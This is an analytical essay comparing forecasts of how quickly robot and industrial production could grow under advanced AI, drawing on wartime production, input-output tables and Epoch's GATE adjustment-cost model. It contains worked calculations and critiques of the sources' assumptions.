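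It is also unclear whether a speed-up would last. In a discussion of Forethought's note, one commenter expected each doubling of production to cut costs by more under superintelligence, which would need fewer trials to find an improvement. A co-author of the note expected a single jump instead. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot, costs would quickly fall to the level that people would have reached after making ten times as many, and would then decline at the usual pace. If costs fall 20% per doubling, as Todd assumes, that jump would cut them by about half. A constant speed-up factor is only correct if the advantage persists as production grows from 10,000 robots to a billion.

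Willow Run and Fremont give some support for a factor of 2 or 3. Larger values depend on how much faster superintelligence could be than any human manager so far, so this evidence does not establish a factor of 5.

### Why Kokotajlo calls it a lower bound

Kokotajlo nevertheless thinks that wartime rates, sped up about five times, should be the lower bound when superintelligence is involved at every level. For the upper bound, he looks to physics and biology, and mentions a scenario from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which AI develops molecular machines with very little equipment. He finds it easier to imagine production growing faster than his estimate than slower, but says his own biases may push him that way.

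Part of this argument is convincing. If AI can do everything wartime managers did, and demand and government support are just as strong, production of a comparable product should grow at least as fast as it did then. Todd's estimate also leaves out robots helping to build robot factories. He doubted this would matter much at first, because there are plenty of human workers, but thought it could keep growth going once companies had trouble hiring.

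These arguments support a lower bound with a speed-up factor of 1. The factor of 5 is a separate guess, so multiplying by it no longer gives a lower bound. Kokotajlo's starting rate isn't a lower bound either, because it is faster than the wartime record. Using the growth that aircraft makers achieved early in the war, followed by yearly doubling, would put the slowest case at about 15 years instead of one.

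### Lee's ten to twenty years

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, expects something close to that slower case. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion in the magazine Asterisk, he and Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, debate when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves without any human labour. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20.

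Lee thinks that going from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots would take 10 to 20 years. He points to Waymo, which has working driverless cars but still needs years to build enough of them and get permission to run them. He also describes visiting Starship, which makes small delivery robots for pavements. The robots worked well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. Six years later the company was much bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human help and thin profit margins slowed their spread.

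Cotra replied that companies were already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that the robots' software was probably a bigger obstacle than their bodies. If AI became good enough to control them, it would have many bodies to use. She asked whether it would be right to extrapolate once everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing growth is quite predictable once it starts. He still worried about reliability, because a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week isn't worth buying, however many the factory can make.

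These forecasters are closer on production than their forecasts suggest. Lee's 100 million or a billion is a stock of robots, while Todd's and Kokotajlo's billion is a yearly flow. Starting from about 54,000 humanoids a year, roughly the pace of 2026, Cotra's hypothetical trend of yearly doubling would produce a total of 100 million in 11 years and a billion in 14, if none wore out. That is within Lee's range. Forecasting a much shorter time requires arguing that AI would make production more than double each year.

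Waymo and Starship are weak evidence against such an argument, because Waymo's cars have to share public roads and Starship's deliveries were not very profitable. AI 2027, by contrast, puts its robots in special zones with few regulations and almost unlimited investment. Those conditions wouldn't make a motor last longer, though. The wartime comparison also provides little evidence about reliability, since the military expected to lose many of its aircraft within months.

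Cotra and Lee also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies would have good reason to train AI on that work beforehand, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by experiment. If she is right, AI could reduce delays caused by inexperience, which accounted for much of the delay at Willow Run, but it would still have to wait for some experiments to finish.

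Lee says that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest he is wrong. Shipments are on course to more than triple in 2026, but few of the robots do work where a mechanical failure would stop a production line.

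## Estimates from what today's factories produce: Forethought and Binder

Forethought and Binder estimate how long today's factories would take to make a second set of factories if they made nothing else. They start with accounts of what existing factories own, buy and produce, so they depend less on judging how closely a past case resembles a world run by AI than forecasts based on the war or Tesla do.

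### Factories and their own output

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's note, compare the buildings and machines of American manufacturing, worth about $5.4 trillion, with the sector's yearly value added of about $2.6 trillion. Using value added avoids counting a sheet of steel once at the mill and again inside a car. Dividing one by the other gives

5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

The web version of the note gives both sums in billions and swaps the numerator and denominator. The sums must be in trillions, because *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the plant and equipment of all private American industry at about $27 trillion.

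The 2.1 years is the time factories would need to produce plant worth as much as they now have. This assumes that all their value added could buy new plant, though much of it now pays wages. It also assumes that new machines sit idle until the full second set is ready. If each machine started work as soon as it was built, the stock would double in 2.1 × ln 2, or about 1.4 years. If 8% of the plant also wore out each year, doubling would take 1.7 years.

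Forethought cuts the two years to one or less because it expects AI to manage factories better. That would require the same plant to produce at least twice as much. Forethought also puts top firms at about three times the productivity of the average firm, which makes a doubling look easy. Binder cites data in which a plant near the top of its industry gets about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs, and he expects AI to close about a third of that gap. The resulting gain of about 17% would shorten 2.1 years only to 1.8.

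Longer running hours are a better reason to expect a large cut, because Binder's growth rate more than doubles when factories run every hour of the week instead of their current hours.

### A robot's earnings

Forethought's other calculation resembles Shulman's, but with a robot that costs twice as much. A $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this payback time because more robots need new factories and building in haste costs extra, a cost that GATE models explicitly. It also shortens the payback time because cheap AI labour would make robots and factories cheaper.

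A rough version of the factory adjustment shows how much it matters. Suppose that robot makers need $2.10 of plant for every dollar of yearly output, like manufacturing as a whole, and that the robots' earnings pay for everything. If the stock of robots grows at a rate g, then for each existing robot, in thousands of dollars a year,

240 = 100g + 210g².

The first term on the right accounts for new robots, and the second for expanding the factories that make them, which also have to grow at the rate g. The solution is g = 0.86, a doubling time of about 10 months. Changing the other assumptions gives a wide range of results.

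| Assumption | Doubling time of the robot stock |
|---|---:|
| Robots pay only for more robots | 3.5 months |
| Robots also pay for factories | 10 months |
| The same, with robots and factories at half the cost | 6 months |
| The same, at full cost, with robot work worth a fifth as much | 28 months |
| Half the cost, and robot work worth a fifth as much | 17 months |

Accounting for the factories nearly triples the doubling time. The value of robot work is also likely to fall once robots are plentiful, which would nearly triple the doubling time again.

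*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats the payback calculation as a soft lower bound on growth, because the calculation counts only the money that robots earn. Outside investors could add more money, but only while robots are a small industry that can draw machine tools and building crews from the rest of the economy.

### One year or a few years

In its main text, Forethought concludes that the number of robots might initially double in "on the order of a year, rather than a month or a decade". In the supporting appendix, it first concludes that "a few years" is likely, then returns to about one year in a later calculation. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number of robots by about 1,000, while doubling every three years multiplies it by about 10.

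In the appendix, Forethought uses history mainly to argue for the shorter end of the range. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was high. Forethought also expects existing capital to move into robot production, so the first robots could be built without new factories. This is close to the argument from wartime conversion, but neither of Forethought's calculations uses the war or East Asia's growth. Most of the historical material in its footnotes is about robot prices, differences between firms and old fears about resources running out.

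These precedents fit the slower conclusion better than the faster one. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars grew by about 41% a year while drawing workers and parts from a much larger economy. The number of robots in the world last doubled over six years, growing by about 12% a year. That slow growth reflects what robots could do and the demand for them, so it is weak evidence about robots that could replace any worker. Still, the one-year figure depends entirely on the accounts and on the gains that Forethought expects from AI.

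Forethought expects AI-directed human labour to raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over. It multiplies 2 for more productive workers by 3 for better-run firms and by 2 for office workers moving to manual jobs, then rounds the result down from 12. One reader doubted the last factor, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide and many office workers might prefer not to work. Another thought the estimate was too low, because the best workers might be further above average than they would be on a bell curve. Neither reader mentioned equipment, but tenfold output would need much more of it or much longer hours, as in Shulman's version of this stage.

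### From years to days

The doubling time would stay constant only if robots never improved. Forethought estimates that growth becomes twice as fast after 1 to 5 doublings. It bases this range on studies of other industries, where production has to double 1 to 2.5 times to halve the cost of hardware and 1 to 10 times to halve the cost of chemicals.

If the robot stock first doubles in a year, and the doubling time halves after every n doublings, then after six halvings the stock doubles in less than a week.

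| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time until the stock doubles within a week | Growth in the number of robots by then |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 years | 64 times |
| 3 | 6 years | 260,000 times |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 billion times |

If the first doubling took three years, all the times in the middle column would triple, so the initial estimate matters even for someone who expects growth to become extremely fast.

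A reader questioned Forethought's figure for computer chips, whose cost it has halving after only 0.2 doublings, when the usual figure is about two. The low figure comes from a study that measures production by cumulative research spending instead of units made, so Forethought's table mixes two kinds of learning curve. Forethought treats chips as an outlier, so its range of 1 to 5 does not depend on them.

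Forethought also estimates how far growth could go before energy runs short. The Earth receives about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. If each robot used 100 watts, as a human body does, 5% of that sunlight could run 10^14 robots, or more than 10,000 per person. That is a billion times the number of humanoids made so far. At that point, the doubling time would be a few days if it fell tenfold for every hundred-thousandfold rise in production, or less than a second if it fell tenfold for every tenfold rise. No factory could copy itself in less than a second, so the learning curve must fail at some point, but the calculation doesn't show when.

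Forethought takes a more believable limit from biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Bacteria are faster, but Forethought prefers to compare the machines to animals with brains, because they would need complex enough behaviour to rebuild an industrial economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in less than 48 hours, and a bacterium that divides in under ten minutes.

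Forethought calls these biological speeds an upper bound. A reader objected that they are a lower bound, because if evolution produced a fly whose population doubles in days, a good engineer might do better. The reader is right that showing one speed is possible doesn't rule out a higher one. It is less clear that the example applies to factories, because a fruit fly finds its food ready-made and only has to produce more flies, while a machine economy would have to mine its own ore and also make turbines and chips.

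Another reader pointed out that a solar-powered factory cannot double faster than its panels generate as much energy as was used to make them, which takes most of a year with current technology. The reply was that duckweed also runs on sunlight and doubles in days, so no physical law sets the limit at a year. That answers the objection for the distant future, but not for the first few doublings, when factories would still be making panels much like today's.

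### Leontief's tables and military planning

Unlike Forethought, Binder traces a robot's parts back to the mine, using input-output tables that record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s. Someone planning to build more aircraft can look up how much aluminium the aircraft need, then the electricity smelters use to make it, then the equipment power stations need, and continue until the remaining amounts are too small to matter.

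In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. Military planners who feared war with the Soviet Union then funded the tables and used them to study how quickly industry could mobilise again. The tables let them see in advance where a weapons programme would cause parts shortages like those of 1942.

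The planners started with a list of weapons and calculated what industry would need in order to make them. Binder instead calculates the fastest rate at which all industries could expand together if they reinvested everything they produced. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate this rate.

### The fastest rate an economy can sustain

An invented economy with two industries, machines and electricity, shows how the calculation works. Robots do all the work, nothing wears out, and new machines start running immediately. Producing $1 of machines a year takes $1 of machines installed in a factory, plus $0.20 of electricity a year. Producing $1 of electricity a year takes $4 of machines installed in a power station.

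To make $100 of machines a year, the factories need $100 of installed machines and $20 of electricity. The power stations need $80 of installed machines to supply it. An installed stock of $180 therefore produces $100 of new machines a year, and the fastest rate at which everything can grow together is

g = 100 ÷ 180 ≈ 0.56 a year.

Output then doubles in 0.693 ÷ 0.56 = 1.24 years, or about 15 months. To stay in balance, the economy has to send $56 of every $100 of new machines to factories and $44 to power stations. If the factories took them all, they would soon run short of electricity.

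Counting only the machine factories would give a rate of 1 per year and a doubling time of about 8 months. Forethought's calculation from manufacturing accounts could be wrong in the same way, because factories depend on mines, builders and power stations, which also have to double.

With many industries, the equation is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists every industry's yearly output, A gives the goods each industry uses up, D gives the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment it needs installed. Only one value of g lets every industry have a positive output, and that value is the economy's maximum growth rate.

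### A doubling in about a year

Binder uses American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. For *The AI Industrial Explosion* he kept the 398 he could match to their products, then added one industry that makes robots and another that sells computing. A $30,000 robot working around the clock replaces about four workers, and a server replaces over a hundred.

His results depend on how many hours factories run. He takes the "emergency" level from a Census Bureau survey in which plants estimate how much they could make with no limits on hours, as in a wartime mobilisation. The last column assumes every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. Each row includes the adjustments from the rows above it. The figures are the months output takes to double.

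| Assumptions | Current hours | Emergency hours | Every hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the equipment | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Buildings and equipment take time to install | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume about half of what could be reinvested | 36 | 26 | 15 |

The first four rows support Binder's summary that a fully automated economy could double in about a year, or in well under two years when construction time is included. He also says an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That figure appears to leave out construction delays, because the table gives 26 months at emergency hours with both half reinvestment and construction delays.

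Binder's magazine article also says that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing would not affect growth significantly. In his technical tables, however, such a rise lengthens the doubling time at current hours from 15 months to 25. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast, but the result depends on cheap robots more than the article suggests.

The main idea from the war in these figures is emergency hours, which raise the growth rate by about 40%. Wartime production supports a rise of this size, since the median aircraft plant in Ilzetzki's data raised its use of capacity by nearly half. But no large industry has come close to the figures in the last column, and robots would have to do maintenance much faster than people to reach them.

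Using coarser data, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for other rich countries. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures he distrusts, doubling times ranged from about a year in France to 1.8 years in Germany, with Japan at 1.4. He could not find reliable data for China but expected somewhat faster growth there, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment.

### Why the start is slower

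The maximum rate applies only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Machinery is about 1% of American output but would be 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and construction would rise from 5% to nearly 20%. An economy that mostly provides housing, health care and shopping has to expand machinery and construction before it can grow at that rate.

The two-industry example shows the delay if it starts from a more ordinary mix. Suppose the economy makes only $10 of machines and $20 of electricity a year, and households use $18 of the electricity. Machine output can grow at the full rate of 0.56 from the start. But electricity output cannot reach $40 until machine makers use $22 of it, which requires them to produce 11 times as much as they did at first. This takes 4.3 years. The next doubling of electricity takes only 1.9 years, because households now use a much smaller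 share of it.

Binder's model of the actual economy, in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, estimates that output of electricity and other utilities would first double in 4.3 years at current hours, then double again in 1.9 years. The first figure matches the example above by coincidence, since the example's numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the same. At emergency hours, the first doubling would take 2.4 years, or about 4 with construction delays. Metal and machinery output would double within months, so two people could use the same model and report very different speeds depending on which output they chose.

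Binder also uses the model to test how much existing capital could help. The United States has about $50 trillion in fixed assets, and his imaginary planner can demolish or convert any of it that people can spare. This brings the doubling of electricity forward by a few months at most, because most of the capital is in use or consists of things like housing, which doesn't help build factories. Conversion could still matter a great deal for robots, which start from a very low level and need a much smaller industrial base than an entire economy does.

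Investors could commit their capital gradually. In a simpler model, Binder assumes they invest a fixed share of GDP in a separate automated economy that reinvests all its own output. With 13% of GDP, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. Even with 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve years, because the automated economy soon grows mostly from its own production.

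Binder compares his robot numbers with Denain and Rivière's. In his model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and later doubles about once a year, close to the doubling time of 10 to 16 months they give for yearly output of mature robot types. He concludes only that his build-up is "not manifestly insane". Binder therefore uses the wartime growth rates behind their range indirectly, to check an answer he already had.

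### Energy, chips and other missing inputs

One reader voted against Forethought's note because robot factories "can't make robot factories out of thin air" and a surge in demand would sharply raise energy and raw material prices. Forethought had already argued in a footnote that resource shortages have never capped GDP growth, because people found substitutes, used less or mined better. Another reader replied that for most of history, people lived at the limit of what their land could feed. Forethought and the second reader are right about different periods, but no economy doubled every year in either period.

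Binder's tables are more useful here because they already include mines and power stations. He estimates that if the economy grew tenfold and the best deposits ran out, copper miners would be working ore with about 0.15% copper, compared with 0.5% today, and would need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. Iron miners would need 1.4 times as much per tonne of iron. Metals are such a small part of the total that the extra equipment would barely slow growth, and aluminium could replace much of the copper.

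Oil is a much bigger problem. Building a second economy's worth of capital would take 700 billion to 1 trillion of the roughly 1.5 trillion barrels that companies can still recover. Building an economy five times as large would take more oil than exists. Switching to nuclear power, or to solar power with four hours of battery storage, would lengthen the doubling time at emergency hours from 11 months to 17 or 18, before construction delays. A reader objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed. In his article, he estimates that the doubling time without fossil fuels would be closer to two years than one.

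Computer chips are harder to judge. A commenter thought that advanced chip factories could become the bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, so the economy could make up for long delays by building a larger chip industry. He acknowledged that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a broader industry in his tables. This is a weakness of the method, because an industry's average costs can look modest even if it depends on a machine that only one company in the world can make. The same problem would apply to the precision gears that limit Denain and Rivière's robot forecast.

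The model also treats the United States as a closed economy, so it assumes that Americans could make the parts they now import as easily as they make similar goods. That is reasonable for a calculation about the whole world, but optimistic for a single country.

Another commenter asked who would buy all this, since nobody needs a new car every other day. The replies pointed to arms races and projects to remake the world, which have no natural limit. Binder's fastest-growing economy makes very few consumer goods and instead makes machines for other machines. It will keep doing so only if someone wants it to.

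### Average and marginal returns

The figure of $2.6 trillion from $5.4 trillion of capital is an average across factories that already have workers, customers and good sites. The return on the next factory, called the marginal return, could be much lower. In Erdil and Besiroglu's growth equation, an additional dollar of capital produces only 30% as much as the average dollar when labour is fixed. Applying that ratio to manufacturing would cut yearly output per dollar of new capital from 48 cents to 14 and lengthen the doubling time from 1.4 years to nearly five.

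The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that forecasts of explosive growth depend on removing this effect. Growth eventually slows if returns to accumulated inputs fall even slightly as the economy grows, but output heads towards infinity if those returns rise. The paper calls the forecasts of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu a "trivial consequence" of assuming that returns rise.

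Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* gives the usual answer, that all the key inputs can grow together once money can also buy digital workers. Money can then buy both the next factory and the workers to staff it, so the marginal return equals the average return as long as no other important input stays fixed.

Land and ore stay fixed, so the objection is correct in the long run. How soon it matters depends on their share in production. If fixed inputs account for 5%, ten doublings of capital reduce the growth rate to 71% of its starting value. With a share of 10% the growth rate halves, and with 30% it falls to an eighth. An economy with diminishing returns to capital could therefore still grow a thousandfold before the slowdown became decisive. The objection is strongest if AI leaves a large and essential kind of work to people.

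Binder accepts that his forecast depends on full automation. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* he writes that people who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, which "may be right" but is a claim about technology, not economics. A person who shared Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented, fairly, that the analysis, which relies on accounting data, shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is.

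### Production methods from 2017 and 1947

Binder calculates the one-year figure by assuming that every industry keeps its 2017 methods. Companies chose those methods when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap, so they bought durable machines that saved labour. With cheap robots and very high returns on investment, companies would not need offices, and they would buy cheaper machines that wore out sooner. The economy would grow so fast that a machine designed to last 30 years would be a negligible part of it for nearly all that time.

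In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder allows for these changes and gets a doubling time of four to eight months. As part of his evidence, he repeats the free-labour calculation with older American tables and finds a maximum growth rate for 1947 that is more than twice the modern one. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers per ton of steel than a modern mill but much less equipment, so it would be the better one to copy if robots made labour cheap.

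He then uses a computer to choose the cheapest method for each product from tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 industries are similar enough across the years to compare. Using only the most comparable goods and removing costs that exist only for human workers, he gets a doubling time of about seven months. Adding less comparable goods and more speculative improvements brings it below five months.

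This use of history is unusual because it takes production methods from the past rather than a growth rate. American industry did not double every few months in 1947, because it had to find workers. The result is less certain than the one-year figure, because prices and products have changed a great deal in 70 years and a table cannot show whether an old process could make parts precise enough for a modern robot.

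Construction delays also become more important as growth speeds up. Binder gives a simple formula for an economy with one industry. If capital produces new capital at a rate k, and each new piece waits τ years before it starts work, the growth rate satisfies

g = k × e^(−gτ).

With k = 0.79 (his rate at emergency hours) and a six-month wait, output doubles in about 14 months. Doubling k to 1.58 shortens this to less than 9 months, but not to 7, half the original time, because each unit of capital still has a six-month wait.

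The formula can also be used to check Binder's result against wartime experience. Willow Run took three years to reach full output, but Ford spent the money gradually and production rose gradually, so the average lag between spending and output was perhaps 18 months. If every factory, mine and power station in Binder's economy had that lag, output would double in about 20 months. At wartime building speeds, then, output could not double within a year, but it would still grow many times faster than in any large economy to date.

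## Epoch's GATE model and the cost of building quickly

Binder represents slow construction as a delay that money cannot shorten. In Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE*, new equipment starts work as soon as someone pays for it, but each unit costs more the faster the total stock is growing. Economists call this extra expense an adjustment cost. Several other forecasters account for it roughly, while the GATE paper gives an equation for it.

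### From computing power to output

In the model, a single planner divides the world's yearly output between consumption and four kinds of investment: computing equipment, research on better chips, research on better algorithms, and all other physical capital. The first three increase "effective compute", which is the number of calculations computers can do, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

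GATE assumes that effective compute automates work through both training AI systems and running them. The systems start out able to do 10% of all tasks. Larger training runs let them do more, and they can do every task once a run reaches about 10^36.5 effective calculations, some 60 billion times the largest run at the start of 2025. The remaining computing power runs the systems, and GATE converts it into "digital workers" by dividing it by the amount each task requires. Digital workers and people produce output together, in an equation much like Erdil and Besiroglu's, and the extra output funds more investment.

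Output can rise a good deal before automation is complete. GATE treats tasks as complements, so the tasks that only people can do limit total output. If digital workers were so plentiful that automated tasks were no longer a constraint, moving from 10% to 30% automation under the default settings would raise output by about 51% with no extra capital, as people move into the remaining tasks. If they couldn't change tasks, the gain would be 29%.

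The loop has no separate robot sector. In its announcement of *GATE*, Epoch AI acknowledges that the model lets AI without a body replace people in every task, though in practice it would often need robots. In the model, a digital worker can weld using computing time but no mechanical arm. The paper discusses separating manual from mental tasks, but calls this highly speculative because nobody has good measurements of how robots would enter production. The model therefore gives no doubling time for robots, but it can still help forecast robot production because it puts a figure on the cost of building quickly.

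### The price of haste

Let V be the value of the existing stock of equipment, N the value of the new equipment added in a year, and S the total spent on adding it. In this simplified notation, the equation for computing equipment is

S = V ÷ (χ × a) × [(1 + a × N ÷ V)^χ − 1].

The timescale a, in years, sets how fast building can go before the extra cost becomes large, and the exponent χ sets how steeply the cost rises after that. The paper's macroeconomic section uses a shorter formula for ordinary capital, S = N + a × N² ÷ 2V, which is the same equation with χ = 2.

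Suppose the stock expands by 100% a year before wear, so that N = V. Ordinary capital has an exponent of 2 and a timescale of 1 year, so the new equipment costs (2² − 1) ÷ 2, or 1.5 times what it would cost without the friction. Computing has an exponent of 4 and a timescale of 2 years, so it costs (3⁴ − 1) ÷ 8, or 10 times as much. Other rates of expansion give these multiples:

| Gross expansion per year | Ordinary capital | Computing |
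|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 1.15 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 10 |
| 200% | 2 | 39 |
| 300% | 2.5 | 100 |

These figures are averages over everything bought in the year. At 100% expansion, the last ordinary machine bought costs twice its normal price, and the last computer costs 27 times its normal price.

The paper's illustration seems to contradict the equation. According to its parameter tables, with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of 1 year, spending 100% of the stock's value in a year means losing "around 70%" of the investment. But setting S equal to V in the equation gives N = 0.73V, so 73% of the money becomes new capital and 27% is lost. The 70% figure is most likely the share kept, mislabeled as the share lost.

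For ordinary capital, the penalty for building quickly hardly matters at the start. The model begins with $450 trillion of capital and $110 trillion of yearly output, so doubling the capital stock in a year would cost $675 trillion, about six times yearly output. Even if people consumed nothing, the stock could grow by only 22% a year, and building that fast would raise the cost by 11%. The penalty becomes important later if automation makes output large relative to capital.

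Binder's economy is already in that position. At emergency hours it can grow at a rate of 0.79 a year, which doubles output in 10.5 months. If the adjustment cost for ordinary capital applied to all of its investment, output would double in about 14 months, the same as with a six-month construction delay. With the adjustment cost for computing, doubling would take 26 months. A forecaster using this equation would have to decide which kind of capital robots resemble. Robots' precision gears are harder to make than most car parts but, as Denain and Rivière point out, much easier to make than chips.

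The tenfold cost for computing is also far above Shulman's estimate for TSMC of 2.4 times the usual price. Yet even a tenfold price might not deter buyers. At that price, his $30,000 chip, which does work worth $100 an hour, would cost $300,000 and pay for itself in 3,000 hours, or about four months.

### Where the settings come from

The appendix bases its timescale for ordinary capital mainly on Groth (2005), *Estimating UK capital adjustment costs*, which covers 34 British industries from 1970 to 2000. Epoch AI takes a range of about 1 to 3 years from that paper. The model's default is 1 year, and the highest value users can choose is 2. At 3 years, a 100% expansion would cost 2.5 times the normal price, compared with 1.5 times at the default.

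A later version of the same research also points to a higher figure. Groth (2008), in *Quantifying UK Capital Adjustment Costs*, found that a 1% rise in investment reduces value added by 0.05%. If yearly investment is a tenth of the capital stock and a fifth of value added, which are round numbers chosen for illustration, the formula gives

a = 0.05 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2) = 2.5 years.

With that timescale, the economy in Binder's model would double in 17 months rather than 14. The low default therefore makes growth somewhat too fast, but growth would still be explosive even after correcting it.

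Groth also found that capital takes 12 years to adjust to a change in conditions. That figure reflects how fast firms chose to move when an extra machine earned an ordinary return, which gave them little reason to pay for speed. If machines paid for themselves within months, the same extra cost of building quickly would be worth paying, and firms would move much faster. The finding is therefore weaker evidence against doubling in a year than it appears.

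The appendix's other source for ordinary capital, Groth and Khan's *Investment Adjustment Costs* (2010), measures a different cost, which is what American industries lose when they change their rate of investment from one year to the next. An industry that bought the same large amount of new equipment every year would pay nothing under that definition, but would still pay under GATE's. The appendix reports the paper's estimates as ranging from 0.1 to 10, and these can't simply be substituted for a. Groth and Khan's earlier paper, *Investment adjustment costs* (2007), is more useful here. It allowed for both kinds of cost in British and American industries, and its estimates put almost no weight on the cost of changing the rate. That supports the kind of cost GATE uses but doesn't settle its size.

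The settings for computing are based on much less evidence. The two-year timescale comes from John VerWey's 2021 study of 635 chip-plant projects between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, depending on the region. The study shows how long a plant takes at a normal pace, but not how much more a company would pay to build ten plants at once, or whether any payment could get one finished in six months.

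The exponent of 4 is an assumption. Epoch AI chose a range of 3 to 5 because chip production depends on specialised machines and materials that suppliers cannot expand quickly. The reasoning is sensible, but with the permitted timescales of 1 to 4 years, this range allows a 100% expansion to cost anywhere from 2.3 to 156 times the normal price.

Groth's 2005 results show the opposite ranking, with computers, software and telecommunications equipment cheaper for British industries to adjust than plant, machinery, buildings and vehicles. This doesn't directly contradict the model, because a British firm's order for computers barely affected the world market, while the world as a whole has to build more chip plants. But the data used for ordinary capital don't support the steep cost of adjusting computing.

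The model's starting values give another reason to doubt it. The initial stock of computing power would cost about $10 billion at the chip price in the appendix, while spending on computing starts at $200 billion a year. With these values, the equation implies that the stock grows by 128% a year and that computing power sells for nearly 16 times its normal price. That multiple looks far too high, since the normal price is based on what buyers were paying for Nvidia's H100 chip. Part of the problem may be that Epoch AI set the stock at about a tenth of outside estimates because not all computing power is available for AI. Without that reduction, the multiple would be about 4.

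Recent chip shipments show how quickly one supplier can expand. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPU AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were also more powerful. But these figures count shipments rather than the stock of chips in use, and Broadcom may have taken factory capacity that other customers would have used. A fair test would need prices and output for the whole industry.

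### Could the war test these costs?

The *GATE* paper, including its parameter appendix, does not cite a wartime build-up or a period of catch-up growth. Groth's British data come from three decades of peace. Groth and Khan's American data cover five decades starting in 1949, including only a few years of the Korean War.

Such data are limited because they cover a narrow range of speeds. If an industry usually expands by 10% a year before wear, GATE's formula for ordinary capital gives a cost multiple of 1.05. A different formula, 1 + x ÷ 2(1 − x), where x is the rate of expansion, gives 1.06, which no statistician could distinguish from 1.05 in real industrial data. At 50% the two formulas give 1.25 and 1.5, and at 90% they give 1.45 and 5.5. At 100% the second formula gives an infinite cost, so no amount of money would be enough to expand that fast.

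A hard limit of this kind is plausible for a whole economy, because it cannot buy machine tools from anyone else. Each industry in Groth's sample could buy them from others and was a small part of the market for building work and machinery, so its costs may be a poor guide to what happens when every industry expands at once.

Peacetime figures may also be too high. Part of the cost of expansion comes from stopping production to install machines and from training people to use them. Robots with copied skills would need less training, and AI might plan the installation better. The figures could therefore be too high or too low, and more decades of peacetime data would not show which.

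Wartime data cover faster expansion. If private capital stayed level, Field's figures imply that American manufacturing capital grew by about 18% in 1942, its fastest year. Adding the 6.5% that GATE allows for wear gives a gross expansion of about 24%. GATE's ordinary formula predicts an extra cost of only 12% at that rate, which is too small to separate from the war's other effects on prices. Economy-wide data from the war therefore cannot be used to estimate what a 100% expansion would cost.

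Individual industries come closer. Floor space in the aircraft industry grew by a factor of about 2.5 from January 1942 to its wartime peak. If that took two years, it grew at a continuous rate of 46% a year. At that rate, the formula for ordinary capital implies costs 1.2 times normal, and the formula for computing implies 3.4 times. A gap that wide might be visible in construction records, such as the cost per square foot of similar plants begun in 1939 and 1942. The investment data that Thompson collected for the Liberty shipyards could support a similar comparison.

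Price controls would make the results hard to interpret. The government fixed many prices and rationed steel and machine tools, so a firm in a hurry often waited for materials instead of paying more for them. Some of the cost of haste would therefore appear as idle workers and half-finished plants. That cost may already be reflected in Field's finding that capital grew more than three times as fast as output between 1941 and 1948. If rushed construction made plants more expensive, the accounts would overstate how much capital the country had gained, and productivity would seem to fall. Changes in what firms produced would have the same effect, so the two can't be separated using his totals.

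The equation also works poorly for new industries, because it bases cost on growth relative to the existing stock. American synthetic rubber started from almost nothing, so the equation would give its first plants an enormous cost multiple, although they took only a small share of the country's steel and labour. It would do the same for the first large humanoid factories. The equation fits an industry that is already big enough to strain its suppliers. Even for such an industry, wartime data could show only how costs behave at the lower end of the speeds forecasters have in mind.

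### Growth of 23% in 2027

With GATE's default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on the model, call this extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux*. Epoch AI tells users that the results are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch's forecasts, and that the general patterns are more reliable than the numbers.

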